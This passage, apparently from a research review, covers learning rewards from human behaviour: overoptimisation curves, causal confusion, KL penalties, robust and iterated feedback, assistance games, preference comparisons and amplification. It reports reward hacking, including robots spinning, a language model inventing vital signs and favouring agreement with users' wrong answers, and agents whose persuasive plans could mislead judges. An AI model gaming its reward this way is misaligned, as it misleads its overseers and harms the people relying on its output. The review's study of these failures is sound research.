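Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust explain how much a record of choices can determine. If people follow the noisily rational formula with β = 1, then

ln(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

The choices therefore show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either action is. For example, in a problem with 10 states and three actions, the choices supply 20 independent numbers, while the reward function has 30.

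Economists usually make up the difference by assuming that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions (*rational expectations*) and that the discount factor is known. They also assume that the hidden influences on people's choices follow a particular distribution, and that the reward of one *anchor action* is known in every state. In the example, the anchor action assumption fixes 10 of the 30 rewards, and people's choices then determine the other 20.

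A 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction used stopping as the anchor action and gave it a reward of zero. Assumptions like this can't be checked against the choices used to infer the rewards. A model with the wrong anchor can still fit those choices perfectly, but its inferred rewards will be wrong and may lead to false predictions when conditions change.

Different data can sometimes replace an assumption. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learner can identify the reward, up to a constant, by observing someone in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. Another result shows that experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Both results still rely on a correct model of how people choose.

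Economists can also assume that the reward is known and infer people's beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. In one study of professional tennis, economists assumed that servers only wanted to win the game. This let them infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

Rawat and Rust describe two field experiments in which a model of this kind, based only on the control group, correctly predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is good evidence that the models capture something stable about people. But it doesn't show which of people's choices were mistakes, and the standard economic model treats none of them as mistakes.

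Rawat and Rust doubt that people are so rational, given that a program can beat every human at chess. They report relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether people choose poorly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are irrational. One exception is a 2020 study of YouTube comments, which assumed that attention has a cost and tried to infer both this cost and people's rewards from their behaviour.

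## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard?

An agent that optimises a learned reward usually improves at first. With further optimisation, it may reach situations where the learned reward is wrong, and its true return can then fall, sometimes below the demonstrator's. This problem is especially serious for an agent meant to surpass people, because it has to do things people have not done, and human behaviour gives little evidence about how good those things are. Several remedies reduce the danger, but most also limit how far the agent can improve.

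### Leaving the demonstrated states

A learner fits its reward to the states that people reach. An imitator mostly stays in those states, so errors in the reward elsewhere do little harm. A policy that outperforms people often goes to other states, where nobody has tested the reward.

Suppose several walkers want to reach the station quickly and safely. None of them crosses the railway line, so the records contain no evidence about the danger of crossing it, and the learner infers only a reward of −1 per minute.

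| Route | In the records? | Return under the learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | Yes | −7 | −7 |
| Longer street | Yes | −10 | −10 |
| Past the shops | Yes | −12 | −12 |
| Path through a yard | No | −5 | −5 |
| Across the railway line | No | −4 | −104 |

The learned reward is exactly right for every recorded walk, but it ranks the railway line first. More records of the same three routes would not change this. A learner that avoided all unrecorded routes would stay off the railway line, but it would also miss the path through the yard, which is the only way to do better than the walkers.

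Better planning can make the result worse, because an agent that considers every route will find the railway line, which an agent that considers only a few may miss.

### Small errors and large regret

The demonstrations may include some bad outcomes, but too few to affect the measured error much. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A language model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a good one otherwise. The true and learned rewards are both 0 for a good answer, but for a bad answer the true reward is −1 and the learned reward is 1. The learned reward is therefore wrong by 2 on 1% of answers, so its average error is only 0.02.

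Optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × learned reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here λ measures how hard the model is optimised. With λ = 1, bad answers rise from 1% to 2.7% of the total. With λ = 5 they reach 60%, and with λ = 10 they reach 99.6%. At λ = 10 the average true reward has fallen from −0.01 to about −1, although the learned reward was nearly always right about the original model's answers.

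Dandapanthula and colleagues proved a general limit on the damage:

regret ≤ (λ/2) × C × V.

Here V is the variance of the learned reward's error on the labelled data, and the regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. C, the *coverage factor*, is the largest ratio of how often an answer could appear after optimisation to how often it appears in the labelled data. In the example, bad answers go from 1% to 99.6%, so C is about 100. A small error guarantees a small regret only if the labelled data include a fair share of the answers the optimised model will produce. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a similar bound, in which the distance from the training data amplifies the reward's error.

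### Rewards that track the wrong feature

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same gap between accuracy and performance in simulated robots. They learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts, using the same kind of ranking loss as T-REX, then trained new policies on those rewards. The robots had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch a patient's itch.

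| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance from the mouth and its position along the line of approach decreased together. The learned reward depended on position instead of distance, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head scored even higher than feeding the patient. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good attempts. The learned reward therefore gave higher scores to fast movement, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

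Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*. The reward depends on something that accompanied success in the data but did not cause it. These policies scored higher on the learned rewards than policies trained on the true reward did, so the poor results were not due to weak optimisation. T-REX's failures on Hero and Pong may have had similar causes.

Several changes made the confusion worse. Adding noise to the comparisons sharply reduced performance while test accuracy stayed high. One reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In a separate feeding test, the success rate was 97.3% when the reward network received information about the food and 4% when it didn't. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so its absence prevented the learner from finding the right reward but didn't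 make the task too hard.

Using a larger reward network did not solve the problem either. In one comparison, it matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely in the states the trained robot went on to visit.

#### Training a new agent from scratch

A learned reward can also appear sound because the agent trained alongside it behaves well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing learned rewards and training a new agent on each. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer improved its own performance but made the new agent's worse.

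McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better agent supplied too many examples of good running and too few of the steps between bad running and good. A new agent starts out running badly, so it gets poor guidance. IRL could have the same problem, since skilled demonstrators rarely show how to recover from a beginner's mistakes.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a learned reward is optimised further. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model stood in for the humans. Its scores counted as the true reward, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. The language models optimised against these smaller models had already learned to imitate answers written by people.

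They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They measured the change in behaviour by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if two policies choose every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward was approximately

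- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. It is back to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. The learned reward keeps rising throughout.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks in true reward and smaller declines afterwards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The simulated judge's opinion was correct by definition, so these experiments left out the errors human judges can make about what people want.

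#### Later evidence about the curve

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using scores based on a checklist. The model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score it was trained on rose to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

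But the true return doesn't always rise and then fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran 30,400 small experiments with randomly generated tasks and imperfect rewards, and found this pattern in only 19.3% of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

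Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. Suppose someone wants to get as far north as possible but has a faulty compass that sends them east-north-east. They make some progress north until they reach a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. Following the compass as closely as the fence allows now takes them south-east, so they lose some of that progress. In a reinforcement learning task, the fence corresponds to the limits on how often a policy can visit each state and take each action. Once an agent reaches such a limit, it may be able to increase the learned reward only by giving up some of the true reward.

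#### The extreme case

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the decline could end in disaster. They study an agent that optimises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes have little value, so an agent that skilfully pursued an arbitrary goal would do much more harm than one that acted at random. For example, a robot with random controls would fall over, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve that goal.

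Under these conditions, they prove that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable results. The theorem matters most for agents that can bring about a huge range of outcomes, and is much less worrying for a program that can only land a simulated spacecraft.

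### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the agent moves from demonstrated behaviour. Designers often do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the true reward at any given KL divergence. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on a robot, which also found ways to exploit the penalty and performed even worse.

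Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true return can fall. In their tests, the rule always prevented the fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the strength of best-of-n sampling to find the best stopping point, and reports significantly better results than ordinary best-of-n sampling.

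Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement such limits allow. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a learner that has seen M comparisons may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting policy. Its gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

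where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is the smaller term, a limit of 2 allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a limit of 8 allows 4σ. Doubling the possible gain therefore means moving four times as far by this measure.

Moving further helps only if there are enough data. With p = 1, the maximum gain under the formula is 3.9σ from 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ from a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated judge, the highest true reward closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

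If the starting policy imitates a person, these formulas put a price on the trade-off that Cotra described between safety and new strategies.

### Allowing for several possible rewards

A learner can also keep a range of plausible rewards instead of settling on one. In the station example, suppose it assigns a 2% probability to a hidden penalty of 10 in the yard, perhaps because of a guard dog, and a 0.5% probability to a hidden penalty of 100 on the railway line. The table shows three ways to judge each route.

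| Route | Expected return | Average return in the worst 20% of cases | Worst plausible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7 |
| Path through a yard | −5.2 | −6.0 | −15 |
| Across the railway line | −4.5 | −6.5 | −104 |

An agent that maximises expected return crosses the railway line. One that prepares for the worst plausible reward takes the main street, so it only matches the best walker. An agent that looks at the worst 20% of cases takes the path through the yard and does better than any walker. If it looked only at the worst 5%, it would take the main street.

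*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents a method that lets the user balance expected return against average return in the worst cases. It outperformed earlier methods that considered only one of these. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains how a cautious agent of this kind can still surpass its demonstrator. The agent imitates the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward, and departs from the demonstrations where it is confident that some states are better than others.

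This protection depends on the learner being uncertain about the reward. If it assigned zero probability to trains being dangerous, all three ways of judging the routes would favour the railway line.

Training several reward networks can help detect uncertainty, because their predictions often differ in unfamiliar states. McKinney and colleagues tried this in a small world with two rooms. Most of the data came from one room, and single networks sometimes assigned high rewards to places in the other. New agents trained on a single network's reward had mixed results, and some earned almost nothing. When the rewards from five networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. However, the networks can all be wrong in the same way if they are trained on the same misleading data.

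### Collecting new feedback

When an agent reaches new states, people can judge its behaviour there and the learner can update its reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a small language model and a simulated judge. After one round, hard optimisation eventually drove the true reward below its starting level. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even when the model moved far from its starting point, but some over-optimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

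The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected and restarted the language model from its original state every round. Restarting limits how much the model can improve over the rounds. But when Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, over-optimised models were hard to correct, and some never recovered.

Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns from adding rounds of training. If the learner covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward is b d ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

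More feedback doesn't always solve the problem. Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons of a robot's latest behaviour in each of 50 rounds, but the robot still performed poorly, even though the learned reward remained accurate on test comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that corrected rewards generally worked for new agents. However, in a blood glucose monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

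Choosing which behaviour to label can make feedback much more useful. Dandapanthula and colleagues use *envelope sampling*, which selects answers that could become common after optimisation even if they are rare beforehand. They tested it on a language model that answered general-knowledge questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after being optimised for a reward that favoured agreement with the user. Corrections based on 256 of the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while corrections based on 256 answers chosen by envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

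In a second test, a language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the learned reward was higher for notes that included vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers corrected the reward using eight labelled notes.

| Language model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Optimised after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
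| Optimised after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The quality scores came from another language model, not from doctors. Envelope sampling prevented most of the harm in this test, but the optimised model was barely better than the original.

### How much error an agent can afford

True reward can fall from its peak and still be higher than it was before optimisation. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, the gain peaked at d = 2.5, but the model remained better than the original until d = 5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines *reward hacking* as optimising a learned reward that agrees reasonably well with the true one under the original policy, and getting a policy with a lower true return than the original. In its traffic example, average speed is a good guide to commuting times under ordinary driving, but a policy that optimises speed does worse than typical human drivers.

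Some errors reduce the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. A higher learned reward then always means a higher true reward on average. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the learned reward. The declines in their experiments must therefore have come from other errors, probably in unfamiliar situations.

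The sufficient condition for beating a demonstrator also allows moderate errors in the learned reward, especially when the demonstrator is weak. But it requires a limit on the error in every state, including states no demonstrator has visited, so accuracy on the demonstrations can't show that the condition holds. In the station example, the learned reward was exactly right for every recorded walk but wrong by 100 at the railway line.

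## Does it help to learn narrower aims or keep the human involved?

Narrower aims are easier to infer, and people who stay involved can correct an agent or teach it things their ordinary behaviour doesn't show. Agents trained in these ways have helped people more than agents trained to imitate did, and have learned movements nobody could demonstrate. But improvement stops when people can no longer convey what they want, judge the results or break a problem into parts they can handle.

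### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In 2015, Christiano distinguished *ambitious value learning*, which tries to infer a person's preferences over long-term outcomes, from *narrow value learning*, which tries to infer the subgoals the person is pursuing. Cotra later drew the same distinction between broad and narrow IRL.

Ambitious learning is hard partly because it raises many questions that people haven't settled, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, which kinds of creatures matter, and what to do with technologies that don't exist yet. A narrow learner can leave these questions open. Where someone's preferences are inconsistent, it only has to do as well as a person would and make improvements that people would reliably recognise.

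Christiano also raised the main objection to narrow learning. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than humans can, but it may not be able to infer from a person's current subgoals which of those plans is best. For example, an agent can't infer from the walker's wish to catch the 8:15 train whether the walker should move to another town.

His main reply was that some subgoals are useful for almost any long-term aim. People want to gain resources, understand the world and stay in control of their AI systems. An agent could pursue these with all its ingenuity and let its user decide what the resources are for. It would need a reliable concept of "meaningful control", but it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed.

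Christiano also suggested that an agent could help people think better about their aims. It could correct mistakes in someone's reasoning without knowing what conclusion they should reach, and then treat an outcome as valuable if the person would judge it valuable after long reflection. Finally, people with good assistants might make very sophisticated plans themselves, so help with short-term goals might be enough.

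Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested an idea close to the first reply by training an assistant to increase its user's *empowerment*, meaning the ability to bring about the changes the user wants. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and the acceptance rate for its suggestions was 31% higher. This suggests that people value an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but the study didn't test long-term plans.

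#### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned these replies in an online discussion with Rohin Shah. One problem is that subgoals can become obsolete. People want dollars to buy things, but a learner that knows only that people want dollars might keep collecting them after the currency collapses. Shah agreed that a narrow learner wouldn't notice such a change by default, and knew of no research on the problem. Shah hoped the agent could work out when to ask for new information. Until then, it could keep its user's options open. Shah also expected most changes in priorities to be gradual.

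Dai doubted that a narrow learner could tell which options were worth keeping. Someone who has memorised a multiplication table without understanding multiplication can't work out products outside it. Similarly, a learner with a list of useful resources may be unable to value a new one without some idea of what people will eventually use it for. Shah replied that the agent would learn something about people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering. It would use this knowledge to interpret their subgoals but would not try to maximise those values directly.

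Dai's other worry was about machines helping people to reflect. Human reflection may be safe only because people can't do everything they want to their own minds. Dai imagined someone who wishes to become completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. A helpful machine might grant the wish, but without one the person has to keep thinking and eventually sees that the wish was a bad idea.

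Shah described these hopes as speculation and knew of no mathematical theory behind them. Fulfilling them would also make narrow learning less narrow, since the agent would need some of the knowledge that an ambitious learner seeks. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah treats the difference between narrow and ambitious learning as one of degree. A system that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, and one that helps with all their life goals is close to ambitious value learning.

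### Assistance games

Another approach is to let the person and the machine work together while the machine is still learning. Researchers study this with *assistance games*, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative IRL, described earlier, is the basic version. At each step, the human and the robot both receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

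The robot also pursues the aim on the human's behalf. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If it adopted the reward it inferred, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would make the person's coffee while the person washed.

#### Why the best behaviour may be a poor lesson

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this isn't always the best way to behave in front of a learner. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

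Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The table compares a choice meant to teach the robot with the human's best behaviour when working alone.

| The human makes | Reward for the human's items | The robot makes | Reward for the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If the human makes two staples, the robot learns that staples are worth more but not how much more. Making one of each instead loses 0.02, but it shows the robot that the two are worth about the same, and the robot's better choice gains 4.1. The best joint strategy is for the human to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. If all values of θ are equally likely, this teaching raises the average total by only about 0.4%, because it matters only when the preferences are nearly balanced.

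Teaching matters more when a robot has strong initial beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires a block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives A a probability b and assumes that the human is acting alone, a block at the side raises this to at most

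2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33. The robot then completes shape B whatever the human does. A robot that assumes the human is teaching it can infer that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side means A. This removes the limit, but other researchers have warned that such a robot may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people are trying to teach.

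#### How hard the games are to solve

The robot has to consider every preference the human might have when it plans, which takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn from experience. Using the paper's efficient algorithms, the two eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless NP, a class that contains many famously hard problems, is easier than most computer scientists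 believe. This is a worst-case limit, so an assistant may do better on a particular task. Even 63% of the best joint result could be far more than the human would achieve alone.

### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant can't see. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

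With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that it might then stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for helpful moves. It adapts the method behind AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go.

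The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several models of their behaviour. Models that chose actions mainly to maximise reward, including one that approximated noisy rationality, predicted people's behaviour poorly and built much faster than people did. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. The best results came from a model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

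The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One predicted what the builder would do next and acted when it was confident. The other was trained further on the actions of a human expert who played the assistant. The table shows the results with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
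| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the assistant that imitated the expert 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after someone had removed one or two.

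AssistanceZero clearly beat imitation but did not reach the human expert's level. The comparison may understate what imitation can do, because only nine of the recorded sessions included the expert. During training, the simulator had access to the correct house and supplied the true reward. AssistanceZero therefore learned to infer which house someone was building, but not whether another house would suit them better.

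#### Asking questions in words

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. Its method, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request and simulates the user's answers to a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

For example, suppose an agent gives a 70% probability to the walker wanting only speed and 30% to the walker liking the longer street. The short route has an expected return of −7. If the agent asked first, it could choose the right route in either case, for an expected return of

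0.7 × (−7) + 0.3 × (−5) = −6.4.

The question is therefore worth asking if it costs the walker less than 0.6 minutes' worth of trouble.

In a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct the result afterwards with little effort, REVOIR often estimated that asking had no benefit. But language models played the users, and real people may answer less clearly.

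The choice of simulated user also affects training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that larger simulators produced better assistants when they had been trained to act as users, but brought no significant gain when they were general language models told to play the part.

Assistance games therefore still need a good model of people. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games mainly a tool for analysis and said that people's cognitive limits restrict how much they can tell a machine about their goals. The basic game also assumes that the human already knows θ. If the walker is wrong about what would make life better, a robot that learns θ perfectly from the walker will repeat the mistake.

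### Learning from comparisons

People can also teach a machine by judging its attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted agents to learn tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. Their method repeats three processes during training:

1. The agent practises behaviour that scores highly under the current learned reward.
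2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The learner updates the reward to fit all the choices so far, with a ranking loss like the one T-REX later used.

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and so is controlling every joint of the robot by hand, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip repeatedly and land upright each time. No demonstrator's skill limited the result. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching, so there is no score to compare with a human's.

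*Preference Transformer* (2023) later taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. Its learned reward depended on earlier movements as well as the current one, which was necessary for counting the rotations. An agent trained with a reward based on each moment separately failed to learn the trick.

Human judgments sometimes worked better than the official reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely passes another car by chance, so it gets little guidance from the score. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with the same reinforcement learning method.

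Feedback had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned only part of the task. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

#### Where judgment runs out

The method stops improving when people can no longer tell which result is better. Even in the simple game Q*bert, 5,500 human comparisons did not teach the agent to finish the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Longer clips might help with a game, but a plan for a city's transport or a country's economy is much harder to judge. People could wait to see how such a plan turned out, but each result might take years.

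Learning slows as the judges' accuracy falls toward 50%. Suppose judges compare the same two plans independently and the learner follows the majority. If each judge is right 60% of the time, about 65 judgments give a 95% chance of the correct answer. If each is right 51% of the time, the learner needs about 6,800. At 50% no number is enough, and below 50% more judgments make the wrong answer more likely. An agent that learns to look successful can push their accuracy below 50%, because its worst plans may be the most persuasive.

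### Iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification* tries to help people judge problems that are too large for them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person who answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI system. It works as follows:

1. The person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the system answer the smaller questions.
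3. The person combines their answers.
4. The system learns to give the combined answer directly, without the person's help.
5. The person uses copies of the improved system to tackle harder questions.

To compare two transport plans, the person might ask about their costs, usefulness and risks. One copy could estimate construction costs, and another could look for groups of passengers the plans would serve badly. The person would still decide how much each consideration mattered. Each step relies on judgments a person can make, but after many rounds the system may approximate the work of an enormous team.

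Christiano and colleagues present amplification as an alternative to IRL for tasks beyond human ability. For these tasks, IRL would need to predict what people would prefer if they could think much better, and their behaviour alone can't confirm that prediction. With amplification, people judge what counts as a good answer as they combine the answers to smaller questions, so the learner doesn't need a separate theory of human mistakes.

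#### What it assumes

The central assumption is that a person with several copies of the system can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement can compound over repeated rounds. If each round makes the answers 10% better by some measure and the system learns them perfectly, 25 rounds multiply quality by almost 11. If the system loses 5% of the quality each time it learns, the same 25 rounds multiply it by only about 3, and if it loses 10%, quality slowly falls.

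OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) also assumes that people can break a task into clearly smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. The training questions have to include every kind of smaller question that comes up. Errors must stay rare, because an answer that depends on 100 independent parts, each with a 99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The system also has to remain faithful to people's aims, both when it learns and when many copies work together.

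Researchers first tested the system on five simple computing tasks. One was to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is applied up to 64 times. A question about 16 shuffles can be split into two, first asking where the item is after eight, then where an item in that position would be after eight more. The system learned all five tasks almost as well as one trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split up questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

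These results show that a system can learn to solve a whole problem when its only guidance is how to split it up. But a computer program did the splitting, so the results don't show that people could do the same for transport planning. Christiano and colleagues also expected that in many real applications the system would learn a reward from the assisted person and then maximise it. Such a system could exploit errors in that reward, just as an IRL agent can.

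### What each route needs from people

The table compares the routes, which can be combined. For example, a person could use amplification to judge two complicated plans and then give that judgment to a learner as a comparison.

| Route | What people must supply | Where it stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Evidence of their long-term values, and assumptions about their mistakes | Where the assumptions fail or people have no settled preferences |
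| Narrow value learning | Up-to-date evidence of their subgoals | Where those subgoals can't show which plan is better |
| Assistance games | Knowledge of their own aims, and informative actions, answers or corrections | Where they can't convey their aims or the robot misunderstands how they communicate |
| Learning from comparisons | Judgments of the agent's results | Where they can't tell which result is better |
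| Iterated amplification | Ways to split up questions and combine the answers | Where splitting no longer helps or accumulated errors cancel the gain |

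## What have language models shown about passing the human level?

Language models can outperform the people whose text they learn from, sometimes by imitation alone. Models trained on rewards inferred from expert demonstrations have reasoned and written better than models trained by plain imitation, but they fell short of the experts where a comparison is possible. Models trained with an automatic check generally did better than those trained on inferred rewards.

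### Four training signals

Developers can train a language model with four kinds of signal, and they often combine several.

| Signal | What the model learns to do | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Predict what people wrote | None |
| Human comparisons | Write answers that score highly under a learned reward | Inferred from which of two answers people preferred |
| Human demonstrations | Write answers that score highly under a learned reward | Inferred from examples of expert answers |
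| An automatic check | Write answers that pass | A proof checker, a test suite or an answer key |

Only comparisons and demonstrations involve inferring a reward from people, and IRL in the strict sense uses demonstrations. Expert answers are demonstrations, but the usual way to learn from them is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict each answer piece by piece. This is a form of behavioural cloning, so it counts as imitation rather than IRL.

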